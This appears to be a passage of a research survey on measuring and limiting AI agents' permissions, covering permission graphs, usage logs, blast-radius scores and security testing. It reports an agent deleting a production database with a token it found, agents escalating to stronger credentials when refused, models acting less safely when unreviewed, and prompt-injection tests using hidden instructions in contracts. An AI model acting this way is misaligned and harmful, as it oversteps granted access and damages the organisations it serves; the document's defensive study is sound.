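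Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo for systems in which nobody can delete anything. The question is decidable if every command checks only one condition, but undecidable if commands may check two. The combined links in a permission graph don't cause this problem, because the graph has a fixed number of nodes. The problem would return if the program treated every possible new account as a separate node.

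Shi and colleagues use a similar argument to show that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. A permission graph avoids this problem because it includes everything the agent could do, however unlikely.

### Take-grant

A system with simpler rules can be much easier to analyse. In the same year as the undecidability result, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, presented a case in which the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the system. This line of work led to the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph and allows four kinds of change:

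- Take: a user with the "take" right over something can copy any right it holds.
- Grant: a user with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the user holds.
- Create: a user can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a user can give up rights.

According to Bishop, an algorithm can determine in linear time whether somebody could ever acquire a given right, even if users can create as many nodes as they like. It looks for certain paths of "take" and "grant" links instead of trying out sequences of changes. If these links connect a set of users who all cooperate, any right that one of them has can reach the others, whichever way the links point.

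People don't always cooperate, so the model has a separate test for theft, in which someone obtains a right that none of its original holders gave away. The distinction between cooperation and theft is harder to maintain for agents, because hidden text in a contract can cause a salesperson's agent to share a folder she never meant to share. It is safer to assume that any agent that reads text from outsiders will cooperate.

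Each workplace service has its own rules for sharing, groups and approvals. These rules don't match the take-grant rules exactly, so the linear-time guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

### Attack-graph tools

Tools that look for attack routes avoid the undecidability result by treating a possible change as an ordinary link. If the service desk can reset Bob's password, BloodHound draws a link from the service desk to Bob, because anyone who controls the service desk could log in as him. It does the same for permission to add members to a group. The search then runs on a fixed graph, as if every such change had already happened.

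This approach is older than AI agents. *MulVAL*, by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, combined software vulnerabilities with information about how machines on a network interact, in order to analyse networks of thousands of machines. BloodHound began covering agents built on Microsoft's platforms in July 2026. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) explains that the graph can now follow a route from an employee who is allowed to use an agent, through the builder's credentials, to cloud resources that the employee's own account can't open.

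A graph for such agents therefore needs links to the agent as well as from it. Some people may only use the agent, while others can edit its instructions and so direct what it does with the builder's access. The most worrying case Shamir describes is an agent that anyone with a web link can use without signing in. If it acts with an employee's credentials, a stranger may be able to reach whatever that employee can.

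SpecterOps sells BloodHound Enterprise, and Shamir gives no figures for how often companies have these routes.

### A graph that decides each request

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) use a graph to decide whether an agent may do something, instead of only analysing its access afterwards. Their framework adds agents, sessions and delegations to the sharing rules a company already has. An agent can view a document only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation, such as a project, and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who can view the document. Delegations can have conditions, such as expiring after an hour.

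In one of their examples, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which lets one helper read documents and another write code. A design document contains an instruction to push the company's code to production. The document reader may be fooled into trying this, but the system will refuse because the reader only has permission to read.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their system allows an agent to do something only if some person has the same permission, a valid chain of delegations runs from that person to the agent, and the agent's session covers the resource. The agent loses access when no such chain remains.

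The proof wouldn't rule out permission creep at the hypothetical company. The salesperson can read 19 folders, so the assistant could read all of them if she delegated broadly and its session covered the whole company. The framework controls only requests that pass through it, so it wouldn't stop anyone from using the token directly. And if the document reader repeats the malicious instruction to the coding helper, the helper could follow it, because it has permission to write code.

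The researchers tested the system on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. Their largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relations. Adding the agents raised the median check time from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the average rose to 2.2 times what it had been because some checks were much slower. Checks at these speeds are fast enough to run as an agent makes requests. Finding everything an agent can reach by checking each of the test's 6,000 documents separately would take at least 40 seconds, so it is better to follow the links from the agent.

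*Agent-ZTA* (2026) adds a rule for agents that work for several people. In each request, the agent must name the chain of delegations that supports it, and it can't combine permissions from unrelated chains to get the request approved. The reachability program still has to include the permissions from every chain, because the agent can use different chains for different requests.

### Influence without permission

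A graph of permissions doesn't show that the renewals assistant can influence the outreach agent's emails through the channel they share.

Bishop's version of the take-grant model adds rules for information that moves without a transfer of rights. Under one rule, if one user can write to a place that another can read, the graph gets a dashed link to show that information can pass between them. The dashed links stay separate from the permissions because nobody has gained any authority.

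*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count in both directions because a reply can also carry instructions. The company sets a threshold for how far apart and how sensitive the agents' resources must be before a connection counts. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. For the renewals assistant, this could add the outreach agent's permission to email customers. Parisel stresses that a connection shows possible exposure and isn't evidence that one agent can command another.

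*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one for delegated authority and another for where content came from and where it can go. A system checking a tool call would use both. The authority graph might allow the outreach agent to send an email, while the content graph would show that a customer had written part of the text the email was based on.

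### Errors in the graph

The most obvious error is a missing application. If nobody has collected permissions from the code repository, the program can't find a route that goes through it. Techzine's *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub and Mac environments* reports on extensions that let BloodHound's commercial version follow routes across several platforms. Coverage of a single platform can also be incomplete. Shamir says the extension for Microsoft's agents leaves out several kinds of link, including some that show who can use a shared connection, until SpecterOps can collect them reliably. Leaving them out avoids false alarms, but an agent with no dangerous route in the graph may still have one.

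Credentials are harder to find because they can be in any file. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. BloodHound's collector for Microsoft agents doesn't read credentials or the contents of Microsoft's key vaults, which is sensible for a security tool but leaves the graph incomplete. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* describes a scanner that searches a computer for credentials belonging to AI tools and adds them to the graph. It could find credentials on a developer's laptop, but a scan of one computer would miss a token in a shared folder. If the hypothetical company missed the token in the All Staff folder, its total would be 37 instead of 39, and the missing permissions would be the ones that could destroy the production database.

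The graph also goes out of date. If somebody adds Sales to another group this morning, last night's graph doesn't include the new access, and it may still show access that somebody has removed. SpecterOps's BloodHound records when it last found each link, so an administrator can check old links before acting on them. These dates don't help with new links that BloodHound hasn't collected yet.

Other links exist but are no use to the agent, for example because a token may have expired or a firewall may block the connection. SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable* describes permission to edit scripts in Jamf, which companies use to manage Apple computers. An edited script doesn't run unless someone also sets up a policy to run it, so BloodHound records the permission but doesn't treat it as a route. It treats a GitHub token's access to a repository similarly. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAccess* explains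 that this link shows what the token covers and isn't a direct attack path.

Removing every doubtful link would make the graph look safer than it is, but keeping them all could hide the serious routes among ones that don't work. A company can run the program twice, first with only confirmed links and then with the doubtful ones included. The results for the renewals assistant would be 37 and 39, so the company would know to check the token first. It should remove a link only if something outside the agent blocks it, such as an expired token or a firewall.

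## Comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it uses

The renewals assistant can reach 39 permissions, but a permission graph doesn't show which of them it uses. The simplest measure of excess compares the permissions an agent holds with those that appear in activity logs over a fixed period, often 90 days. If *H* is the set of permissions the agent holds, and *L* is the set of those that the logs show it using at least once in the period, then

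share used = (number of permissions in *L*) / (number of permissions in *H*)

The assistant uses only the three permissions it needs, or 7.7% of the 39 it holds. The other 92.3% are unnecessary for this assistant.

The share of its permissions that an agent uses depends heavily on what counts as one permission. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) counts each kind of action on each kind of resource as one permission. Reading documents is therefore one permission, whether it covers one document or 1,000, and opening a single document counts as using it. By this count the assistant holds six permissions: reading files, reading customer records, writing customer records, posting in chat, reading the database and deleting it. It uses three of them, so its share is 50%, although the counting method doesn't change what it can access.

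A gap in the company's records can also make the share of permissions used look higher than it is. If nobody had found the database token, the assistant would appear to use 3 of 37 permissions, or 8.1%.

### Microsoft's Permission Creep Index

The share of permissions an agent uses, like a simple count, gives every permission the same weight. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index gave extra weight to risky permissions. The index was part of Entra Permissions Management, which covered Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, so it might have covered the hypothetical company's production database, but not its shared drive, customer records or chat.

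According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, the software collected each identity's assigned permissions, its activity logs and information about resources, and updated the index every hour. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* explains that the score combined high-risk permissions, such as those to modify or delete information, with the number of resources a user could access. The scale ran from 0 to 100:

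| Score | Level | Microsoft's description of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | Low | Has few high-risk permissions, uses all their permissions and can access few resources |
| 34 to 67 | Medium | Has some high-risk permissions that they use, or can access a medium number of resources |
| 68 to 100 | High | Has many high-risk permissions that they don't use and can access many resources |

Microsoft's guide gives no formula, so a company couldn't work out how much one unused delete permission added to a score. The high-risk category was also very broad. Microsoft said in 2023 that more than half of the 40,000 permissions on the three platforms were high-risk.

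Microsoft's *Phase 1*, a guide to running the product, suggested reducing an employee's permissions if the score was above 67, and a program's if it was above 33. It set a stricter limit for programs on the grounds that their activity varies less than people's. That is true of the renewals assistant, but the activity of a coding agent that gets a new task every hour may well vary more than an employee's.

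A company could also lower its score without removing any permissions. Microsoft's *Phase 2* told administrators to tag the powerful accounts they expected to have, such as those of infrastructure administrators, which excluded those accounts from the score. This kept known exceptions from hiding new problems, but it made improvements in the score harder to interpret. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) reports that customers who had used the product since 2022 improved by 21 points, but not how much of that improvement came from removing permissions.

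Microsoft stopped selling the product to new direct customers on 1 April 2025. It planned to retire the product on 1 October, then postponed this to 1 November (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*). The index remained in another product, Defender for Cloud, until 2 February 2026, when Microsoft replaced it with recommendations based on whether identities use the roles they have (Microsoft, 2026, *What's new in Defender for Cloud features*).

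### The published measurements

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to show how rarely anyone achieves least privilege. Microsoft reported in its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues found in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022) that 99.8% of GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Oso and the data security company Cyera published a third figure in 2026.

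| Source | Who produced it | Sample | Finding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | The seller of Permissions Management | More than 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% of their permissions | People and ordinary software |
| Koishybayev and colleagues, 2022 | Mostly university researchers | 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories | 99.8% had write access they didn't need | Ordinary software |
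| Oso, 2026 | Two security companies | 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, over 90 days | Workers used 4% of their permissions | People |

None of the three sources measured AI agents. Some of the software in Microsoft's sample may have run agents, but Microsoft gives no separate figure for them. Oso warns that agents will inherit employees' unused access and exploit it, but says its comparison of a human team with an agent is illustrative.

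Microsoft's 1% figure is low largely because more than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. If the 1% is an average across all identities, the active ones used about 2.5% of their permissions. A company can close an idle account, but someone has to work out which permissions an active one should keep.

Microsoft found that the 209 million identities it examined for 2023 used 2% of the permissions they held, and that software identities used 3%. These figures are best treated as rough, because the same report contains an inconsistency. Microsoft also says there are ten software identities for every human one, but its totals of 174.3 million software identities and 34.5 million human ones give a ratio of about five to one.

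The GitHub study didn't compare permissions with logs of their use. A workflow is a set of automated steps that might test or publish code. Koishybayev and colleagues argue that most workflows don't need to change the code itself, but GitHub let them do so by default. The 99.8% therefore probably shows mainly how few developers had changed the default. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed still didn't declare any permissions.

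Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, found a much lower rate of excess. They examined 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from GitHub's most popular repositories and judged 46.3% of the jobs over-privileged. The repositories were different from the earlier ones and the researchers counted jobs instead of workflows, so the lower rate doesn't show that the problem has halved since 2022.

In Oso's data, only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. For an agent that acts for an active employee, the 17% figure is a better guide than the 4%. Oso acknowledges that the companies in its sample already invest in managing access, so other companies could be worse. Both sponsors sell products that address the problem.

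### Needed permissions that look unused

Suppose all of the hypothetical company's contracts expire in December. The renewals assistant might post nothing between January and September, so a 90-day log ending in September would show its permission to post as unused. Removing the permission would break the assistant just before the company needed it.

Moazen and colleagues describe a widely used GitHub workflow step that lists the files that have changed. The step needs permission to read pull requests when a pull request starts the workflow, but needs no permission when a developer pushes code directly. A log that covered only direct pushes would make the permission look unnecessary.

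The chance of this kind of mistake depends on how often the agent uses the permission. If uses come at random, with an average of *t* days between them, the chance that a log covering *w* days contains none is

chance of looking unused = *e*^(−*w*/*t*)

| Average use | 30-day log | 90-day log | 365-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| Once a quarter | 72% | 37% | 2% |
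| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 37% |

Tasks on a fixed schedule are easier to catch. A 90-day log has about a three-in-four chance of missing a task that happens on the same date every year, but a full year's log always includes it.

A permission can also appear unused because its use wasn't logged. Customers must turn on additional logging before Microsoft Defender for Cloud can assess some Amazon identities or any Google Cloud identities. A company that does its own analysis should check that its logs would have recorded an action before treating the permission for it as unused.

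### Used permissions that the agent doesn't need

Suppose the renewals assistant starts adding "checked today" to each customer record it reads. It now uses 4 of its 39 permissions, so the share it uses rises to 10.3%. The assistant looks better matched to its permissions, but it is changing customer records for no good reason.

Agents make this problem worse because they often choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do, as Yang and colleagues found. Every such choice leaves a log entry that makes the powerful tool look necessary. Parkinson and colleagues argue that even when repeated use reflects a real need, it doesn't show that an agent can safely hold a permission all the time. An agent that deletes old test databases every night could still delete the wrong one.

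A program can also use every permission it holds and still have more access than it needs at each moment. Moazen and colleagues describe a GitHub job in which one step reads the code, another reads pull requests and a third comments on them. The job uses 100% of its permissions, but each step can also use the permissions meant for the other two. One of the steps lists changed files, and an attacker who took it over could approve pull requests. In March 2025, attackers took over the software that this step runs and exposed credentials in workflow logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

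Measuring permission use across all of an agent's jobs can also hide excess access. Over 90 days, a coding agent might write to every repository it can access, even though each task needs only one. Calculating the share of permissions used for each task would reveal the excess.

### When the log names the wrong user

The logs may not identify which actions were the agent's. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that some organisations let agents operate under a person's identity, while others use shared service accounts. The renewals assistant operates under a salesperson's identity, so the drive may record her name whether she or the assistant opened a folder.

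Suppose she and the assistant together read eight folders, read and edit two types of customer record, and post in four channels. The logs would show them using 16 of her 37 permissions, or 43%. Nobody could tell from those logs alone that the assistant needs only three. If the assistant regularly searches a folder that she never opens, the company may also decide that she needs to keep access to it.

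Some of this is avoidable if the log also records which application made each request, or if the assistant has its own identity. Neither measure helps with the database token, because the database can't identify who sent it.

### How long the window should be

The log should cover at least the longest regular cycle in the agent's work. For the renewals assistant that is a year, because contracts may expire in only one season. For an irregular task, the log has to cover about three times the average gap between uses to keep the chance of missing it below 5%. Some tasks, like restoring a backup, might happen only once every few years. The person responsible for the agent would do better to list the permissions for these as needed than to wait for them to appear in a log.

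With a long window, a company takes longer to notice access the assistant no longer needs. If the assistant stops needing a folder in January, a one-year log will show the folder as used until the following January. A company can reduce this problem by using the last 90 days of logs to find candidates for removal, then checking a full year before it removes anything.

New agents don't have a year of logs. When Microsoft lengthened Defender for Cloud's window from 45 to 90 days, it also stopped labeling identities less than 90 days old as inactive. That avoids false alarms, but a new agent could hold far too much access during those three months. From the first day, reviewers can compare the agent's permissions with a written description of its task.

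### Testing a removal

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) says companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". That is probably true of most unused access. But a permission that somebody needs about once a year has roughly a 78% chance of looking unused in a 90-day log, and that person would notice if it were revoked.

Microsoft's guide describes a more careful process, in which an administrator builds a new role from a team's past activity, checks the list of permissions, adds anything missing, and then replaces the old permissions with the new role. Microsoft recommends starting with software accounts, because their steadier activity makes disruption less likely. For rare needs, its product let people and programs request a permission for a limited time, so they didn't have to hold it continuously.

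The company could first run the renewals assistant in a test environment with only its three permissions, using last year's contracts, including those that expired in December. It should then compare the test reminders with the ones the assistant posted in real use. Checking only for error messages could miss a failure, because an agent that can't open a folder might report that no contracts are expiring.

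If the test goes well, the company can suspend the other permissions before deleting them, and keep a record so it can restore them quickly. It should log every request refused during the suspension. Somebody has to check what task the agent was doing when it was refused, because it may have been able to do the task another way without that permission.

Refusing an agent's request carries an additional risk, because the agent may then try a more powerful tool or credential, as the PocketOS agent did. The company should therefore revoke the database token before it starts refusing the assistant's smaller requests.

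Some evidence suggests that careful restrictions break very little. Moazen and colleagues built software that gives each step of a GitHub job only the permissions it needs for the event that started the job. They tested it on 46 repositories, and every job that had worked before still worked, except one that the software blocked by design. But GitHub workflows follow written steps, so an agent that plans its own work would need broader tests.

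## Measuring the harm an agent could do

A company that wants to remove the renewals assistant's 36 unneeded permissions has to decide which to remove first. To do this, it has to estimate how much harm each permission makes possible, because the permission graph's count of 39 gives every permission equal weight.

### Reach, blast radius and what an agent can finish alone

OpenAI distinguishes three quantities in its August 2026 guide to agent security. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

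Suppose the hypothetical company changes its customer records system so that a manager must approve every edit the assistant makes:

| Quantity | Renewals assistant now | With approval for edits |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | 39 permissions, and everyone in ten chat channels | The same |
| Effective blast radius | Altered customer records, confidential files posted in chat, possibly a deleted database | Bad edits that a manager misses, confidential files posted in chat, possibly a deleted database |
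| Maximum completed effect | Rewriting every customer record | Posting confidential files in all ten channels |

The approval step prevents the assistant from completing its most harmful action alone, but doesn't limit what it can read. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad email, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may have another way to disclose them.

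It is harder to decide whether the database belongs in the blast radius. The assistant can read the token but has no tool that can use it, so it can't complete a deletion alone. However, it could post the token in a channel, where a coding agent might find and use it. The company should therefore count the deletion as part of the blast radius until it revokes the token.

Approval steps matter more because models often don't become more careful when nobody will check their work. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off 157 records of agents at work just before a risky decision and asked 20 models what to do next. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, the models' responses became unsafe in 52.3% of the cases they had handled safely. Other language models judged which responses were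 safe, although the researchers checked those judgments against people's.

### Why a weighted count isn't enough

The simplest way to include harm is to give writes more weight than reads. Suppose each read scores 1 and each write scores 3, with posting and deleting counted as writes:

| What the assistant can reach | Reads | Writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 folders | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Four types of customer record | 4 | 4 | 16 |
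| Ten chat channels | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Production database | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 69 |

The ten chat channels score 30, while the power to delete the production database scores 3. The weights also make it harder to choose a fix. Making customer records read-only lowers the score from 69 to 57, but unsharing the folder that holds the database token lowers it only to 64.

Giving deletion a higher weight would help only for a while, because enough trivial permissions will add up to a higher score than a single catastrophic one, whatever its weight. At 31 points, deleting the database would outrank the ten channels until somebody added the assistant to an eleventh.

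A better score would consider what each permission affects. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, rates resources from 0 to 1 on three factors and combines them:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
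| Customer's personal data | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The ratings are illustrative, but their order is sensible. Adding them up would bring back the old problem, because seven calendar entries would total 0.98, more than the database's score. Each score also rates a resource rather than an action, so reading the database would score the same as deleting it. Muruaga scores individual actions separately, and that score determines whether an action needs approval.

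Shi and colleagues instead score an action by the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the effects could spread, so a low rating on one factor can't hide a high rating on another. But with Muruaga's numbers, this method would rank an email to an outsider (1.0) above the production database (0.9), because nobody can take back a sent email, even a harmless one.

A single number makes it easy to compare hundreds of agents. For assessing one agent, a short list of the worst things it could do, and how the company would notice and undo each, is more useful.

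### Reversibility, sensitivity, speed and delay

Whether an action is reversible depends on the system as well as the action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) points out that adding text to a file is reversible only on a drive that keeps old versions. Railway's 48-hour delay likewise made deletions through its API reversible.

The sensitivity of data matters most when an agent reads it, because reading doesn't change the data. The assistant's access to 19 folders might be harmless if they contain lunch menus and holiday calendars. If one contains payroll, the company can't undo the disclosure once colleagues have read it.

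The company also has to notice the harm before it can repair it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats reversibility as the chance of detecting the harm multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the company notices 80% of wrongly changed prices and can correct half of those, it can reverse 40% of the errors. The company would notice a deleted database within minutes, but a discount that the assistant raised from 5% to 15% might go unnoticed until the next audit.

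Speed determines how much the agent can do in the meantime. If the agent can change *r* records a second, the company takes *d* seconds to notice and *v* seconds to revoke access, and there are *N* records in all, then

records changed = the smaller of *N* and *r* × (*d* + *v*)

Suppose the assistant can edit two records a second, and the company has 20,000. If the company takes 30 minutes to notice the edits and 15 more to revoke access, the assistant could change 5,400 records. A limit of one edit a minute would reduce this to 45. The limit would not disrupt the company's work, because the assistant has no reason to edit records.

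Revoking access quickly helps only with harm that takes time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the attacker who stole Cloudflare's support cases exported them in just over three minutes. No security team is likely to react that quickly, so the company has to prevent such actions or be able to undo them.

### Parisel's distance between permissions

Parisel proposed a more formal measure in July 2026, based on the idea that an agent is more dangerous when its permissions span distant parts of an organisation. For example, an agent that handles invoices and production servers would be more dangerous than one that handles two kinds of invoice.

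The model arranges the company's resources in a tree. The whole company is the root, at depth 0. Divisions are at depth 1, departments at depth 2, and so on down to individual resources. To compare two resources, the calculation finds the nearest branch that contains both and takes its depth, *D*. If *m* is a multiplier for sensitivity, then

distance = *m* × 2^(−(2*D* + 1))

In Parisel's invented company, Operations contains Finance and Engineering, while Corporate is a separate division. The worked values use a multiplier of 1.75:

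| Resources compared | Nearest shared branch | *D* | 2^(−(2*D* + 1)) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two resources in the same Finance team | The team | 3 | 1/128 | 0.013671875 |
| Two Finance teams | Finance | 2 | 1/32 | 0.0546875 |
| Finance and Engineering | Operations | 1 | 1/8 | 0.21875 |
| Operations and Corporate | The whole company | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |

The multiplier ranges from 1 to 2, based on a label that records whether the resource involves direct access or approving access for others, and whether its confidentiality, integrity or both need protection. A resource also inherits the labels of the branches above it. The calculation uses the higher multiplier of the two resources.

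Each step up the tree makes the distance four times as large, while sensitivity can at most double it, so organisational separation always matters more. For example, two highly sensitive resources in different Finance teams have a distance of 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625, which is half the distance between two ordinary resources, one in Finance and one in Engineering (1 × 1/8, or 0.125).

Suppose the renewals assistant's contracts folder belongs to a Commercial division and the production database to a Technology division. They share only the root, so with a multiplier of 1.75 their distance is 0.875. The ten chat channels can't outweigh that distance, because the measure is the largest distance between any two permissions, not a sum. On this point the measure is clearly better than the score of 69.

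### Influence between agents and least autonomy

Parisel uses these distances to decide which links between agents to include in the influence graph. If two agents share a resource, the model takes the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they can message each other directly, it compares all their permissions. It draws an arrow from one agent to the other if the largest distance is at least the company's threshold.

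In the worked example the threshold is 0.21875, so an arrow appears when a pair of agents spans Finance and Engineering.

A system satisfies what Parisel calls "least autonomy" if it meets three conditions:

- **Budget:** no two permissions within an agent's effective autonomy (its own and those of every agent it can influence) are further apart than a set limit, which is 0.5 in the example.
- **Authorisation:** somebody has explicitly approved every arrow in the influence graph.
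- **No collusion:** no agents can combine their influence and permissions in certain prohibited ways.

Collusion here covers three situations, none of which requires intent. An agent approves access and can influence the agent that receives it, an agent can influence whoever approves its requests, or linked agents can together reach two areas the company wants to keep apart.

The example has ten agents. One can write audit evidence in Operations and read legal records in Corporate. It has no contact with any other agent, but the distance between its two permissions is 0.875, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. In another case, an agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release something to the first. Both agents are within the budget and the company has approved the connection between them, but they fail the third condition because the first agent can influence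 a decision about its own access.

The second agent also writes its decision to a queue that the first one reads. That link has a distance of only 0.013671875, so the graph leaves it out.

### Problems with the distance model

The measure ignores the severity of operations, a limitation Parisel acknowledges and leaves to future work. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so an agent that can only read and delete the production database scores zero, as does one that can only delete it. If the renewals assistant lost the power to delete the database but could still read it, the distance between the database and the contracts folder would stay at 0.875.

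The threshold can also exclude a dangerous link. Suppose the company has revoked the database token, and its customer records and chat channels all belong to the Sales department, at depth 2. The outreach agent reads only the renewals channel. The largest distance between something the renewals assistant can write and something the outreach agent can read is then 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. This is below the threshold, so the graph has no arrow between the two agents, even though a hidden instruction could pass through the channel and end up in an email to customers. For agents that share a resource, the calculation considers what the second agent can read, but the harm here comes from what it can send.

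An arrow from one agent to another doesn't prove control either, because the second agent might ignore everything the first one writes, or software might remove everything except a date. In a chain of several agents, each link may carry different data, so possibly no data can pass from one end to the other.

The results are also sensitive to numbers that somebody has to choose. Three of the four arrows in the example have a value of exactly 0.21875. Raising the threshold to 0.22 removes all three, along with both cases of collusion. Lowering the multiplier from 1.75 to 1.7 while keeping the threshold would do the same. Neither change would affect what the agents can do, so a company could adjust the numbers until its current arrangement passed.

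Parisel also notes that the model doesn't represent time, so it ignores delays in revoking access and the order of actions, and that its labels don't cover availability or financial loss. The only evidence for the model is the invented company, which illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show that a large distance predicts serious incidents. The model is most useful for flagging agents whose permissions span unrelated departments, and a company would still need a separate list of severe actions.

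### Trying the agent's credentials on planted records

A company can check some of these estimates directly by finding out what the agent's credentials can do. For the renewals assistant, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Plant harmless test records, such as a fake customer, a file with a distinctive phrase and an empty chat channel. Put some where the assistant should have access and others where it shouldn't.
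2. Write a short script that uses the assistant's own tokens, from the same network, to read, edit or post in each place. No language model is involved.
3. Compare the results with the permission graph. If the script reaches something that the graph says is out of reach, the graph is missing a link. If the services refuse a request the graph predicts, the link may be out of date or a safeguard may have worked.
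4. Record how long it takes anyone to notice.

The tester should try deletion on a copy of the database, with a token created the same way as the real one, because running the script against the production database could cause the harm the test is meant to measure. Planted records cover only the places where someone puts them, so a handful can't represent a drive with 200,000 files.

Muruaga used a similar idea to test software that checks an agent's tool calls. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test inserted the attacker's call directly, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the software stopped every attempt to send data out. Attempts to destroy data succeeded 4.0% of the time, down from 38.6% without the software.

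Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the malicious action was of a kind the task also required, such as creating a calendar event. The renewals assistant has the same weakness, because software that lets it post reminders may also let it post false ones.

### Simulating a hostile document

A second test includes the model. The tester hides an instruction in a contract, asking the assistant to find the planted file and post its distinctive phrase in the test channel. If the phrase appears, outsiders who write contracts can direct how the assistant uses its access.

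Such tests can easily measure the wrong thing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examines one in which 39 of the 43 hidden instructions never reached the agent, though the software counted all 43 as attempted attacks. The software also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. When Shaw rescored 258 runs by what the agent did with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

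The reported success rate of attacks on one model fell from 62.8% to zero in a corrected test. The model had read the hidden text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it. The original test overstated the risk, but understating it would be worse for a company, because an agent that never sees the hostile text looks perfectly safe.

For the renewals assistant, the tester has to put the instruction in a contract that is about to expire, or the assistant may never open it. The tester should then check any channel post for the planted phrase, since a post without it could be an ordinary reminder. Keeping a full record of the tool calls also helps.

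A test should detect any route to the harmful result. Owiredu-Ashley grades what an agent does on a seven-level scale, from no harm to a chain of increasingly serious actions. In one experiment with GPT-4o mini, a defence that removed the email tool reduced the attack success rate from 40% to zero. But in one of 55 runs, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event instead, which the original test missed because it looked only for an email. Another defence reduced successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but runs at the two most severe levels rose from one to three out of 50. These are small numbers from an old, cheap model, and the three other models in the study did nothing harmful.

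A test in which every attack fails also needs enough runs to show that the risk is low. *DefenseComposer* (2026) gives a 95% upper limit of 8.8% on the success rate of an attack that fails in all 40 runs. The limit for *n* runs without a success is roughly 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), so a company would need about 380 such runs to bring it below 1%. For the 720 failed attempts against Anthropic's newer models, the limit is about 0.5%. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker can write new ones.

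*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which would make their task easier than a customer's. Still, at a rate of 0.5%, a persistent attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 139 independent attempts.

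### Timing a full revocation

Revoking an agent's access can take longer than expected, because stopping the agent and removing its authority are separate operations. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave access tokens working elsewhere, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. It recommends practising incident response before giving agents broad autonomy, including a drill with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

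In a drill for the renewals assistant, someone would report a suspicious edit and start a clock. The security team would then stop the assistant and revoke its database token and its access to the drive, customer records and chat. Meanwhile, the tester's script would try each credential on the planted records every few seconds. The clock should stop only when every credential fails, because an "access revoked" message may refer only to the refresh token.

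Suppose the team revokes the refresh token for customer records after 15 minutes, as planned, but the current access token works for another hour. Including the 30 minutes needed to notice the problem, the assistant would have 105 minutes. At two edits a second, it could change 12,600 records instead of the 5,400 the company expected.

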